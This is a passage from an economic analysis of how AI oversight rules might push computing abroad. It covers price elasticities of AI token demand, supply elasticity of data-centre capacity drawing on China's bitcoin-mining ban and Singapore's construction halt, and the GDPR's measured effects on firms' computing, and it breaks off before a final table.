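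According to OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*, daily use of Terra rose to 5.6 times its level in the preceding weeks during a temporary discount, and use of Luna rose to 13.8 times. Use of OpenAI's more powerful Sol model, which launched on the same day but was not discounted, rose to only 1.1 times. These figures imply elasticities of about −1.9 for Terra and −1.1 for Luna, calculated using logarithms because the changes are so large. Some of the increase may reflect publicity around the temporary offer, and a regulatory cost would not have a matching publicity effect that reduced use.

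Much of the response came from customers switching from other developers' models. Terra and Luna went from 0.7% to 7.8% of all tokens on OpenRouter, and about three-quarters of that gain came from other developers' shares. Most of those developers still processed more tokens than before, though Anthropic processed fewer. OpenAI's volume nearly doubled while its share rose from 7.1% to 12.4%, which implies that total use of the platform grew by up to about 15%. But at the average pace in Lisk's data from the previous winter, usage would have risen by about 12% over the same interval without a discount. The episode is therefore good evidence that customers switch when one product becomes much cheaper, but little evidence about whether the discount increased total use.

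It is also hard to tell how many new customers stayed, because OpenRouter gave no separate figure for them. Of the more than 100,000 customers who used Terra or Luna during the discount, including those who had started earlier, about 32% used them again in the six days after it ended, and 18% used them at least as heavily as before.

Daily use of the two models was 38% higher in those six days than during the half-price offer, even though both prices had doubled when the offer ended. OpenRouter infers that the customers who stayed were much larger than the typical customer. If they were still expanding their use of recently launched models, that growth could easily have hidden the effect of the higher price. Comparing one fortnight with the next in a market like this can give an elasticity with the wrong sign.

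### Falling prices and total use

Ramp, a company that manages corporate spending, has data on what American businesses pay for AI. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*, from September 2026, put the average price of a million tokens at $0.68, down 41% from $1.15 in March. Token volume was growing, but Ramp doubted it was growing fast enough to offset the lower prices. Among the 1% of firms that spend the most on AI, median spending per employee fell by 9.7% in August, to $7,205 a month, though summer holidays may explain some of the drop.

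Kharazian (2026) reported in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that spending then recovered to a new peak in October, up 1.65% from September, while the average price of tokens fell by 21% in about a month. Since spending stayed roughly level, the quantity bought must have risen enough to offset the lower price, which looks like an elasticity of about −1.

But this doesn't measure how total use responds to price. The average price also falls when customers choose cheaper models, even if no seller changes what it charges. The share of tokens from the most advanced models dropped from 53% to 45% between early August and early September, and businesses told Ramp that they were making cheaper models the default for their staff. Use was also growing because models improved and companies found new tasks for them. Ramp's *The tokenmaxxing comedown* reports that businesses' average monthly spending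 on tokens rose 13-fold between January 2025 and January 2026, but lower prices don't explain all of that growth.

The price of AI is hard to define because the product keeps improving. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the task. Yet Demirer and colleagues found that OpenRouter's customers paid roughly the same average price per token throughout 2025, because they switched to better models as these came out. Token prices therefore don't reflect the effective price cut that customers get when they pay the same amount for a much better model.

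The evidence suggests that total use responds less than proportionately to price in the short run, perhaps much less. The long-run response could be larger than proportionate, but nobody has separated it from the effects of better models and wider adoption.

The world-market formulas in the previous section use the elasticity of demand for compute, so the elasticity for tokens has to be converted. Suppose that compute makes up half the price of a token and that the elasticity of total token use is −0.5. If compute becomes 10% more expensive and sellers pass on the full increase, tokens become 5% more expensive and customers buy 2.5% fewer. The elasticity of demand for compute is then −0.25. Demand for compute would respond more strongly if developers also switched to smaller models or more efficient software.

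In the earlier example where data centres abroad could expand easily, changing this elasticity from −1 to −0.25 raises the leakage rate from 50% to 80%.

None of these estimates covers demand for training compute. A developer bases its training budget on the revenue it expects from a future model and on what its rivals are doing, so token prices are weak evidence of how it would respond to a 3% testing cost.

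### How OpenRouter's customers differ from other buyers

Most of the formal estimates come from OpenRouter, a small and unusual part of the market. Nagle and Yue estimate that it accounts for just under 1% of all spending on running language models. Its main customers are app developers, many of them at start-ups, who have chosen a service that makes switching easy. Almost half of its recent tokens went to programming. A hospital or bank with a negotiated contract, a security review and software built around one supplier would probably switch less. Ramp found that only 6.4% of the businesses that pay for AI on its platform use such routing services.

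OpenRouter's customers are probably also unrepresentative of all AI users, but the direction of the error is less clear. A start-up with little money may cut back faster than a large company when prices rise, but a large company may have more low-value uses to drop.

Ramp's customers are also unrepresentative, since they are American businesses that chose its platform. Kharazian reports that even within that group, 1% of businesses provide 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue. He reports that these are mostly technology, finance and technical-services firms backed by venture capital. The total response to a cost increase therefore depends largely on a few heavy users, and estimates that weight every customer equally could miss most of that response.

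Some buyers accept higher prices. *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Anthropic's average price per token had been nearly double OpenAI's all year. Yet in August, 43.8% of Ramp's businesses paid Anthropic, while 39.8% paid OpenAI. Kharazian told Roytburg that Anthropic probably had some pricing power but was losing it, as OpenAI won a growing share of tokens with lower prices.

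### Regulatory costs that are not price rises

Even a reliable price elasticity would only partly predict how regulation affects demand. A testing requirement can add cost, but it can also delay a product, remove a feature or create legal risk for the buyer, and customers may care more about these effects than about a price rise of a few per cent. Willison (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic each launched a flagship model in November 2026 priced 20% below its predecessor. Customers might barely notice a 3% compliance cost next to price changes of that size, although it would still put the regulated seller at a disadvantage.

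A delay could cost a seller much more. In Demirer and colleagues' data, each extra point on the capability index goes with a price about 4% higher. The median token on OpenRouter came from a model scoring 30 in January 2025 and from one scoring 44 at the end of the year, a gain of about 3.5 points every three months. At that rate, a seller whose newest model arrived three months late would have a product worth around 14% less than its rivals' products. This estimate is rough, because the link between price and capability is a correlation and some customers don't need the newest model. But for the developer whose testing duty cost 3% of its project, a three-month wait for approval could easily matter more than the cost of testing.

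Moving abroad can also slow a service down. Demirer and colleagues estimate that a 1% longer wait for the first token of an answer reduces a host's usage by about 0.13%. If that held for large changes, a host that doubled the wait by serving customers from a distant data centre would lose about 9% of its usage, which is more than it would lose by staying and passing on a 5% compliance cost.

Lost features and legal risk are harder to convert into prices. If a developer removes a feature to comply, a customer who depends on it may leave even if the price falls, while other customers may not notice. For a hospital or bank, legal risk can be a single large liability that does not depend on how many tokens it buys.

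Regulation can also increase demand. A bank may prefer a supplier whose models have passed an independent test, because that reduces the bank's risk and the checking it has to do itself. If the bank values this at 3% of the price, a rule that adds 3% to costs might not reduce its purchases. Consistent with this, Nagle and Yue suggest, but did not test, that trust keeps customers with expensive closed models. Other customers would pay to avoid the monitoring that some rules bring. Studies that follow purchases before and after a rule takes effect, such as those on cloud use under European privacy law, capture both reactions, so they are a better guide to the overall response.

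## How quickly can computing capacity move or be built elsewhere?

Leakage under an origin-based rule also depends on u, the elasticity of supply outside the regulated region. That elasticity depends on how firms get more compute abroad. Sending a workload to an existing data centre takes hours or days, shipping chips to a building that has power takes months, and building a new site takes years. The evidence on u is indirect and comes from AI capacity figures, bitcoin mining, and ordinary data centres in Southeast Asia and the United States.

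### Where AI compute is now

The regulated region's market share is easier to measure than u. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The estimate relies on customs records, which are useful because nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging. A Taiwanese news report on the same research, 何's *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (2026), adds that the American share of new compute reached 78% in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but they are less powerful on average.

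The best figure for Europe is older. A chart in MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), based on data from Epoch and the Federal Reserve, gives the United States 75%, China 15%, the EU less than 5% and everyone else about 5%.

So the earlier examples with a 75% market share roughly describe the United States acting alone. An origin-based rule in the EU would leave more than 95% of the world's compute outside its reach. These shares are based on where the chips are, not who owns them. Epoch estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so a customer who leaves the United States may well end up using a data center owned by another American company.

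### Sending a workload to existing capacity

A small job can move to one of a provider's foreign sites within hours, but a large one takes longer if there is a lot of data to copy. The main limit is spare capacity, which can be gauged from the hourly rental price of chips. If the price abroad jumps when a few large customers arrive, there was little capacity to spare.

At least one important market has very little spare data centre space. Fitch Ratings' *Singapore's Capacity Constraints Steer Data Centre Growth In Malaysia* (2026) cites an estimate that Singapore's data centres were more than 95% occupied in the first half of 2026. In neighbouring Johor, Malaysia, vacancy in colocation centres (which rent space to customers for their own machines) had fallen to 0.7%. These figures measure empty space, not idle chips, but a newcomer could not have rented much there without displacing an existing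 customer.

A rich developer may be able to move a training run abroad by outbidding the users of existing capacity there. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* concludes that most AI compute probably doesn't go to the leading developers, so much of it is used by others whom they could outbid. If a developer did this to escape a testing requirement, the amount of computing abroad would stay the same. Leakage measured by volume would therefore be zero, even though a risky training run had moved abroad and displaced a less risky workload.

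Work can also move abroad more easily from a region that has a smaller share of the world's compute. If the United States has 75% and its users tried to send a tenth of their work abroad, they would need 30% of the capacity in other countries. If the EU has 5%, all of its workloads would fit into about 5% of the capacity elsewhere. World capacity has recently grown by about 5% roughly every three weeks. Those new chips already have buyers, but a shift of that size would be hard to notice in the world price after a few months.

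The largest training runs can be moved to fewer places. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that Epoch counted more than 60 of the biggest AI data centres in operation or under construction in July 2026, three of them in China. Epoch estimates that one Chinese site, Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. A developer that needs a site like Colossus 2 can't replace it by renting small amounts of compute in a dozen countries.

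### Shipping chips

The owner of a working AI chip rarely has a good reason to move it. Disconnecting, shipping and reinstalling it takes weeks or months, during which the chip generates no revenue. Sending the next shipment of new chips somewhere else is easier.

New chips make up so much of total computing capacity that where they are installed could quickly change countries' shares. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) estimates that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold per year since 2022. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) finds that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024. Suppose total capacity grows 2.5-fold over the next year. In the extreme case where a country starts with 75% of it, keeps every chip and receives no new ones, its share would fall to 30% by the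 end of the year.

Chip supply can grow rapidly without being elastic. Output has grown because customers committed enormous sums years in advance, and a 5% rise in the price of compute would not produce many more chips this year. TSMC still makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), and the chips need specialised memory, which is another bottleneck. Epoch expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and thinks the share could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory.

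A chip shortage limits the world's total compute, but buyers can still choose to install chips in a different region. Both regions buy from the same few chip makers, whereas the formula in the earlier section assumes that each region has its own supply, so outside data centres expand only when the world price rises. Suppose those makers can deliver 100 chips this quarter, and 75 would normally go to the regulated region. If the rule leads buyers to install five of those 75 elsewhere, the regulated region loses five chips and other countries gain five. Leakage is then 100%, even though total supply is completely inelastic.

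In the short run, a regulated region is protected from leakage mostly because other countries are short of buildings with power for the chips. The highly inelastic supply of chips protects it less than it first appears to.

### Building new sites

The largest AI data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The record for the power capacity of a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Most of these large sites are in the United States, so construction may take longer in countries with less experience.

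Money is probably not the main obstacle for the biggest companies. Five of them expected to spend more than $700 billion on American data centres this year, according to Levy (2026), *Here's all the ways that data center controversies have transformed the midterm elections*. Epoch's study of Anthropic's expansion also suggests that financing is unlikely to be the immediate constraint, although Epoch expected the capital spending of five large technology companies to overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026.

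Electricity, land and permits are harder to get quickly. Fitch reports that much of the capacity announced in Asia is still at the planning stage, and that completing it depends on utility connections, land, permits, financing and equipment. It concludes that how fast the Singapore and Johor market grows will depend more on the availability of infrastructure than on demand.

American demand is especially hard to meet from abroad because it is so large. *Hyperscalers have got a huge PR problem with data centers* (Pringle, 2026) cites a McKinsey forecast that US demand for data centres will rise from 25 gigawatts in 2024 to more than 80 in 2030. Johor, one of the world's fastest-growing markets, has about 1.1 gigawatts in operation. Moving all of the forecast US growth abroad would take around 50 times that capacity.

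Owners also have to trust that the destination will stay safe and its power supply reliable for as long as the data center operates. Epoch warned in April 2026 that a prolonged crisis in the Strait of Hormuz, following war in Iran, could disrupt Gulf investment in AI. A company that saves 3% on compliance could easily lose more than that to an unreliable grid or a war.

### China's ban on bitcoin mining

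The fastest large relocation of computing on record followed China's ban on bitcoin mining in June 2021. Miners run specialised computers that repeatedly guess at the answer to a mathematical puzzle, and the winner of each round receives new coins. The hashrate, the number of guesses per second, measures the network's computing power.

China's share of bitcoin mining was falling well before the ban. *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021) used location data from four mining pools, which are groups of miners who combine their computing power and share the rewards. China's share of the world hashrate fell from 75.5% in September 2019 to 46% in April 2021, while the American share rose from 4.1% to 16.8%. Comparing 2019 with late 2021 would therefore wrongly attribute this earlier decline to the ban.

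When China's mining ban took effect, the world hashrate dropped by 38% within the month. Because the drop roughly matched China's share just before the crackdown, Rauchs (2021), in *Geographic shift*, infers that Chinese miners shut down at about the same time. By the end of August, the United States had 35.4% of the hashrate, more than double its April share, and Kazakhstan's share had risen from 8.2% to 18.1%.

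Most of that American gain came from the fall in China's share, because if China's 46% had disappeared and nobody else had added a machine, the American share would still have risen from 16.8% to 31%. Absolute figures better show what moved. Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) puts American mining at 26.2 exahashes per second in June (an exahash is a billion billion guesses), 42.7 in August and 71.0 the following January. American mining therefore grew 63% in the first two months, though that includes new machines as well as ones from China.

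These numbers give a rough elasticity of supply. Bitcoin pays out a nearly fixed number of coins per day, however many machines compete for them. With 38% of the computing power gone, each remaining machine would earn about 1.6 times as many coins. American mining also grew about 1.6-fold between June and August, which implies an elasticity of about 1. But it had already been growing quickly, and subtracting its growth trend for the first half of the year lowers the estimate to about 0.6. Neither estimate accounts for changes in the price of bitcoin or for Chinese owners who needed to plug in their machines somewhere, whatever they earned.

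By late December, the world hashrate had almost returned to its level before the ban, so the temporary rise in coins earned per machine had mostly disappeared. Miners had replaced the lost capacity within about six months without needing permanently higher rewards, as we would expect if long-run supply were very elastic.

However, some of the recovery happened inside China. The Cambridge data showed no Chinese mining in July and August, then 22.3% of the world total in September. The Centre thinks miners could hardly have built that much hidden capacity in a month. It thinks many had probably kept mining covertly, first hiding their location with foreign proxy servers and later switching to local ones as they grew more confident. China still had 21.1% in January 2022, and Hashrate Index's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* puts its share at 14.1% in the last quarter of 2025, more than four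 years after the ban.

So part of the apparent relocation in August 2021 was concealment. An AI regulator that relied on where customers' connections appear to come from could likewise see a move that hadn't happened or miss one that had.

The countries miners moved to also had limits. Mining in Kazakhstan peaked in October 2021, before power cuts and an internet shutdown forced miners to suspend work. The government then raised taxes on mining and began to act against unregistered miners, and the country's share of global mining fell to 13.2% by January 2022.

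AI hardware would probably move more slowly than this, because a training cluster needs thousands of chips with fast connections between them, advanced cooling and engineers to keep it running. A miner needs a cheap building, an internet connection and electricity. Electricity accounts for over 80% of miners' cash operating costs, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report*. Mining involves little data, few staff and no nearby customers, and each machine can work alone. Before the ban, Chinese miners moved with the seasons to follow cheap hydropower. Sichuan's share of Chinese mining rose from 14.9% at the start of the 2020 rainy season to 61.1% at its peak.

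Mining therefore shows roughly the fastest that machines can move, but workloads could move faster. A developer that rents its chips can leave them behind and rent others abroad, as Chinese AI firms already do. The ban also left miners no way to stay in business except to move or hide. A 3% compliance cost would give owners far less reason to do either.

### Singapore and Johor

Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 and began to allow them again, under strict conditions, in 2022. Existing sites could keep operating. The halt limited construction and did not regulate what the computers did, but it is a good example of a small jurisdiction restricting supply next to a neighbour with more space.

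Johor had 10 megawatts of working data-centre capacity around 2020, according to the law firm King & Wood Mallesons. How much it has grown since then depends heavily on what one counts.

| Date | Operating | Operating, under construction and planned |
|---|---|---|
| Around 2020 | 10 MW | no comparable figure |
| February 2024 | no comparable figure | over 1,500 MW |
| First half of 2026 | 1,110 MW | about 4,200 MW |

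The 2024 figure comes from DC Byte (2024), a data-centre research firm, and includes sites at an early stage. The 2026 figures, which Fitch takes from the property firm Cushman & Wakefield, are 1,110 MW in operation, 602 MW under construction and 2,486 MW planned. The firms may define capacity differently, so the comparison is approximate. But more than two years after Johor's total passed 1,500 MW, Johor had only about three-quarters of that amount in operation. Treating the announcements of early 2024 as relocated computing would have considerably overstated the shift.

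DC Byte attributes much of Johor's growth to the halt in Singapore, and King & Wood Mallesons describes developers turning to Malaysia and Indonesia because of it. The timing fits, since Johor had almost no data centres beforehand despite its cheap land and location. But demand for AI and cloud computing also surged, Johor offered incentives to investors, and in 2024 Malaysia and Singapore agreed to create a special economic zone there. Because sites take so long to build, most of the growth in operating capacity must also have come after Singapore's halt ended.

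In 2026, Singapore provisionally awarded 200 MW of new capacity. As a rough estimate, if it had awarded that much in each of the three years of the halt, and all of it had gone to Johor instead, the halt would account for 600 MW, a little over half of what Johor now operates. Some of the lost capacity went to other places, such as Batam in Indonesia, and some projects probably never happened, so on these assumptions at least 500 MW of Johor's capacity would exist without the halt. That figure would be lower if Singapore would otherwise have approved more than 200 MW a year.

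Singapore still has less capacity than companies want. Companies applied for far more than 200 MW in the 2026 award, and Fitch expects much of the unmet demand to go to Johor, which is close enough to serve customers in Singapore with little network delay. An oversight rule that covered only data centres in Singapore would probably push new construction to Johor too, if complying with it were expensive enough.

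Existing data centres stayed in Singapore while new ones were built across the border. Fitch thinks low vacancy and high barriers to entry help the owners of existing sites, so they may even have gained from the restriction. Supply in Singapore was therefore inelastic for old buildings and much more elastic for new ones. Malaysia has tightened its requirements on power efficiency, water and renewable energy as the industry has grown, which reduces the advantage of moving there.

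### American states and local opposition

Data centres can move more easily between American states than between countries, because the customers, the currency and federal law stay the same. Virginia, which has the largest cluster of data centres in the world, exempts data-centre equipment from its sales tax of roughly 6%. In 2019, the state legislature's audit commission estimated that 90% of the investment by companies using the exemption would not have come to Virginia without it.

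Taken literally, that estimate implies that a 6% increase in equipment costs would drive away 90% of investment, a very large elasticity of about −15. I would not rely on this number, because nobody can observe what the companies would have done without the tax break, and they have a strong incentive to say it was decisive. Many other states also offer exemptions, so the estimate describes what happens when one state becomes more expensive than close substitutes. It probably overstates how much investment would leave the country if costs rose in every state together.

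Local opposition is a much stronger deterrent than a sales tax. In November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and backed restrictions or bans in all but one, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). Ohio had 21 of the measures. Several of its towns banned all data centres, while others banned those using more than 25 megawatts, which would exclude any large AI site. The campaigning outlet More Perfect Union counted 47 measures, of which 44 passed, in *The Midterms' Biggest Loser is a Political Lesson* (Slade, Stockton and colleagues, 2026).

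A developer that loses a site this way can move to another town, wait, or drop the project. One month after the vote, the evidence on which of these will be most common is mainly forecasts. Pringle quotes the economist Jeremy Siegel, who expects other communities to welcome data centres that one community rejects. The law professor Stavros Gadinis is less sure. He points to conflicts and permit delays even in Texas and thinks such gridlock is possible everywhere.

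Jamison (2026), in *Power, Politics, and the Changing Geography of America's Data Centers*, expects some states to lose projects to others. He also expects developers to accept worse locations and longer waits for electricity, which will make AI more expensive to provide. If he is right, domestic leakage will be high, but moving will also be expensive.

Current construction is only weak evidence of where projects might go. CBS News' *Data center boom puts Republicans in a bind before midterm elections* (2026) reports research by Cleanview that places 75% of data centres under construction, and 80% of those at the planning stage, in mostly Republican states. The difference could reflect cheaper land or quicker permits as easily as opposition elsewhere, and it doesn't show whether any particular project moved.

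Barnes (2026), in *If America Doesn't Want Data Centers, Where Will They Go?*, suggests that technology companies could build data centers in Latin America in the hope of meeting less resistance. The national figures show no such shift so far. The American share of new AI compute was higher in the first half of 2026 than its average since 2022, but the chips delivered in that period mostly went to sites that companies had chosen a year or two earlier. If the votes of 2026 push construction overseas, the effect will probably not appear until 2028.

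### How large the supply response could be

The table gives plausible ranges for u, the elasticity of supply outside the regulated region. These ranges are judgements based on the cases above, not statistical estimates. The last two columns show the results of the earlier formula for regions with 75% and 5% of the world's compute. As in the previous section's example, the elasticity of demand for compute is assumed to be 0.25.

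| Time since the rule | Main response | Supply elasticity elsewhere (u) | Leakage, 75% region | Leakage, 5% region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks | Use spare capacity | 0.1–0.5 | 9–33% | 28–66% |
| Up to a year | Redirect new chips | 0.5–2 | 33–67% | 66–88% |
| Three years or more | Build new sites | 2–10 | 67–91% | 88–97% |

To estimate the range for the first few weeks, I assumed that 1% to 5% of capacity elsewhere is idle and that a 10% price rise would bring all of it into use. Full data centres can't expand in a month, so I'm fairly confident the response is small. But the vacancy figures cover only two neighbouring markets, and idle chips could be more or less common than empty space.

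The range for the first year is the least certain. It starts near the 0.6 to 1 inferred from mining over two months, on the assumption that AI hardware moves more slowly but has longer to move. The leakage figures in this row could be too low because the formula leaves out chips that go abroad without any rise in the world price.

Supply is very likely elastic over three years or more. Johor's operating capacity grew about a hundredfold in roughly six years, and bitcoin miners replaced the capacity China lost without a lasting increase in their rewards. The upper limit of 10 is arbitrary, and the true elasticity could be higher for a small country that regulates alone. The lower end of the range is more plausible for the United States, because a large shift would require other countries to find tens of gigawatts of electricity. Demand also becomes more elastic over several years, which would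 reduce leakage. With a demand elasticity of 1 instead of 0.25, long-run leakage for a region with 75% of the world's compute would be 33–71%.

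## What did privacy law do to the amount and location of computing?

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a privacy law that took effect in May 2018, is the best-measured case of a rule that raised the cost of computing. The studies in this section cover ordinary business computing, not AI oversight, but the firms rent it from the same kind of cloud provider that AI developers use. The law does not apply to American firms with no European customers or staff, so researchers can use them as a comparison group.

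A firm can't escape the GDPR by moving its servers. The law covers firms established in the EU wherever they process personal data, and firms elsewhere that offer goods or services to people in the EU. It therefore applies to a French retailer that keeps its American customers' records in Virginia, and to an American retailer that sells to people in France.

The law also doesn't require anyone to keep data in Europe. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists the EU as having no such requirement, only conditions on sending personal data abroad, whereas China makes operators of critical infrastructure store it in China. The EU's conditions make it more expensive to process data abroad than in Europe. The GDPR's other duties, such as keeping records, reporting breaches and deleting people's data on request, cost about the same wherever the computer is.

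### How much less European firms computed

*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024, revised February 2026) uses records from 2015 to 2021 from one of the world's largest cloud providers. Demirer also led the separate OpenRouter study described earlier. The records show how much data each customer stored every month and how many core-hours it used, where a core-hour is one processor core running for an hour.

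The main comparison is between about 16,000 EU firms and about 16,000 US firms, and allows for different trends in each industry and size group. Storage and computation had moved together in the two regions before the law took effect. In its first year, EU firms' storage fell by 12.9% relative to US firms, and their computation by 7.8%. In the second year, the gaps were 25.7% and 15.4%. (The paper reads logarithmic estimates as percentages. Exact conversion gives 23% and 14% for the second year.)

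These declines are relative to American firms, so EU firms' storage and computation may still have grown every year, but more slowly. The fall in computation suggests that firms did more than delete old, unused files.

Demirer and colleagues' estimates of the second-year fall in computation ranged from 11% to 26%, depending on which firms they included and how they controlled for trends.

The records come from a single provider, so firms might simply have moved their work to a competitor or to their own machines. Demirer and colleagues checked this in several ways:

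- Firms that appeared to use only this provider showed almost the same declines, 25.8% for storage and 17.0% for computation. This check is imperfect, because the outside database behind it correctly identified only about 65% of this provider's customers.
- Start-ups, which rarely own servers, cut back more than other firms. Their storage fell by 42% and their computation by 20%.
- EU firms were less likely than US firms to stop using the provider altogether after the law took effect.
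- Cloud prices followed similar trends in both regions, so higher European prices don't explain the decline.

Most of the decline therefore probably reflects less computing, not a change of supplier.

The study is less informative about moves abroad because it excludes multinationals, which it defines as firms that used data centres in both Europe and the United States before the law. Demirer and colleagues left them out because the GDPR covered only some of their data and because they might have responded by shifting data, computation or even business operations across the Atlantic. Excluding them makes the comparison cleaner, but it removes the firms that could most easily have moved their work.

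If the GDPR had pushed European firms to compute in America, more of them should have started using data centres on both sides of the Atlantic. Demirer and colleagues found no difference between EU and US firms in how often this happened, though this is only an indirect test of relocation.

### What the law cost these firms

No one can directly observe the cost of complying with the GDPR, so Demirer and colleagues inferred it from how firms changed their mix of data and computation. They first needed to know how firms adjust this mix when ordinary prices change. The elasticity of substitution measures this as the percentage change in the ratio of computation to data when data becomes 1% more expensive relative to computation.

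The estimates of the elasticity of substitution between data and computation rely on differences in list prices between the provider's data centres, together with each firm's past choice of sites. The elasticity was 0.44 for software firms, 0.41 for other services and 0.32 for manufacturers. If data became 10% more expensive, a software firm would use only about 4% more computation per gigabyte. Because firms need data and computation together, a rule that makes data more expensive also reduces computation.

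The elasticity also lets us estimate how much the GDPR raised the cost of data. Suppose the elasticity is 0.4 and a firm's ratio of computation to data rises by 8.4% after the GDPR, beyond what cloud prices and American trends would explain. A rise of about 22% in the cost of data would produce that change. Demirer and colleagues did this calculation more carefully for each firm and found an average increase of 22.4%. That figure includes anything that makes firms treat data as more expensive, such as fear of fines, which can reach 4% of worldwide revenue or €20 million, whichever is greater.

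The 25.7% fall in storage and the 22.4% rise in cost both come from the same behaviour, so dividing one by the other, which gives about −1.1, does not produce an independent estimate of elasticity. If European firms had moved away from data for some unrelated reason, the method would have recorded a higher cost of regulation. The 22.4% is also a rise in the cost of data, so dividing the fall in computation by it would not give an elasticity of demand for compute either.

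Production costs rose much less than the cost of data. Data makes up about 23% of what these firms spend on data and computation together, so the combined cost rose by 3.9% on average. That combined spending is only about 12% of production costs for software firms, 5% for service firms and 3% for manufacturers.

| Industry | Storage, second year | Computation, second year | Inferred rise in cost of data | Rise in production costs |
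|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | −25% | −15% | 28% | 0.62% |
| Other services | −18% | −10% | 20% | 0.16% |
| Manufacturing | −40% | −32% | 15% | 0.08% |

The last column leaves out fixed costs, such as hiring a data protection officer, which do not grow with the amount of data. It still helps explain why a firm might stay in Europe but compute less. Few companies would move to avoid a 0.6% cost, and moving would not free them from the GDPR if they kept their European customers. Some firms stop serving those customers instead, as the next section discusses, but using less data is cheaper than moving or giving up the customers.

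Manufacturers' costs rose the least, but they cut back the most. Demirer and colleagues suggest this is because data and computation are less essential to manufacturers. If the same is true of AI, a rule could reduce AI use most in the industries that depend on it least, even if their compliance costs are relatively low.

### Where new data centres opened

Kässi and Lehdonvirta (2026), in *The Impact of Data Transfer Restrictions on Data Centre Geography*, found no sign that countries with strict privacy laws attract fewer data centres on average, and found the opposite in some countries. We might expect fewer data centres in these countries if firms compute less. The study tracked data-centre openings in 158 countries from 2010 to 2024 and ranked each country's law from 0 (no restrictions on sending personal data abroad) to 6 (every transfer needs a regulator's approval). The GDPR is at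 level 4, and 71 countries had adopted a law at least that strict by the end of 2024.

Kässi and Lehdonvirta compared openings before and after each country reached level 4 with openings in countries that had not yet reached it. The estimated effect was an average gain of 0.7 openings a year, but the standard error was almost 1, so the true effect could easily be zero or negative.

The result was clearer in downstream economies, where more of industry sells directly to consumers and so probably handles more personal data. These countries gained about 1.3 openings a year, a third more than before. Countries whose industries mostly supply other businesses showed almost no change.

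Several findings suggest that the laws caused the increase:

- Openings had not been rising faster in these countries before they tightened their laws.
- Stricter laws went with larger increases.
- Cryptocurrency mining sites showed no response. They benefit from many of the same investment policies as other data centres but don't process personal data, so a general push to attract data centres should have increased their numbers too.

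But the statistical support is not very strong. Kässi and Lehdonvirta looked at six groups of countries, which increases the odds that one shows an effect by chance. Correcting for this raised the p-value for downstream economies from 0.05 to 0.18. When they also capped each country's most extreme years, the estimate changed little but became much more precise, with a corrected p-value of 0.001.

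The ranking of laws is also uncertain. Kässi and Lehdonvirta used a language model to read the laws, and a human reviewer agreed with it on all 20 in a random sample. But when they reworded the model's instructions, between 8% and 14% of the laws they rechecked crossed the level 4 threshold. In their January 2026 draft, 63 countries had reached level 4 and the United States was at level 3, but in the April version the United States is at level 0.

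In contrast, *Regulating the cloud*, a thesis that Lehdonvirta supervised and Kässi advised, found that stricter transfer rules alone did not substantially affect where the biggest cloud companies put their very large "hyperscale" data centres. Energy supply, economies of scale and existing networks mattered more, and providers complied through legal and organisational changes. The two results could both be right if smaller operators built the extra data centres, but Kässi and Lehdonvirta's data don't show who built them. The thesis is probably the better guide to large AI sites.

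The extra openings don't seem to have replaced openings in nearby countries. When one country tightened its law, openings elsewhere in its region stayed about the same. This is a weak test within the EU, because the GDPR took effect in every member state on the same day and so gave firms no reason to move from one to another.

The test also can't detect moves between continents. Kässi and Lehdonvirta consider these unlikely, because data typically takes more than 80 milliseconds to travel between continents and back, compared with less than 20 within a region. That delay is a good reason to keep online shops and payment systems near their users, but not AI training, which has no users waiting for an answer.

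### How a rule can reduce computing and still bring it home

Kässi and Lehdonvirta built a "compliance-quota model" to explain how privacy law could reduce computing but increase data-centre construction. The model treats a law restricting data transfers abroad as a requirement to do at least a certain share of computing at home. The GDPR contains no such quota, but the share represents work that firms consider too legally risky or too laborious to send abroad.

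In an illustrative example, an hour of computing costs $1.00 abroad and $1.20 at home, and existing law keeps 20% of a firm's computing at home. The firm does no more than that at home because computing abroad is cheaper. If it uses 100 hours, 20 are at home and 80 abroad, at an average price of $1.04 an hour.

A stricter law then raises the required share to 50%, which has three effects:

1. The average price rises to $1.10, or by about 6%, because more of the work takes place where it costs more.
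2. The firm uses less computing. With an elasticity of demand of 2 (written as a positive number, as before), its total falls from 100 hours to 89.
3. Half of the 89 hours must be at home, so computing at home rises from 20 hours to about 45, while computing abroad falls from 80 to about 45.

The firm now uses 11% less computing overall, but more than twice as much at home. If many firms respond this way, someone has to build data centres for them, even though total demand has fallen.

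In general, let a be the price abroad, h the higher price at home, w the required share and e the elasticity of demand. The average price is:

p = a + w·(h − a)

A small increase in w raises computing at home if:

e·w·(h − a) < p

When home computing is much more expensive than foreign computing and customers are very sensitive to price, the fall in total use outweighs the larger share done at home, so firms do less computing at home. If computing at home is no more expensive than abroad, firms already do all of it at home and the privacy rule changes nothing.

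The table shows the effect of raising the required share from 20% to 50% under different assumptions. In each case the firm starts with 100 hours, 20 of them at home.

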